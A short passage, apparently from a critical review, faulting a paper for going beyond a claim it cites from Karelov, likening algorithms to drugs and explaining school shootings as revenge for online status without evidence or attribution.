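The paper then goes much further than the claim it cites. It compares the effect of algorithms to that of drugs, and explains school shootings as revenge on a real world that does not recognise status won online. It offers no evidence for that explanation and does not attribute it to Karelov.
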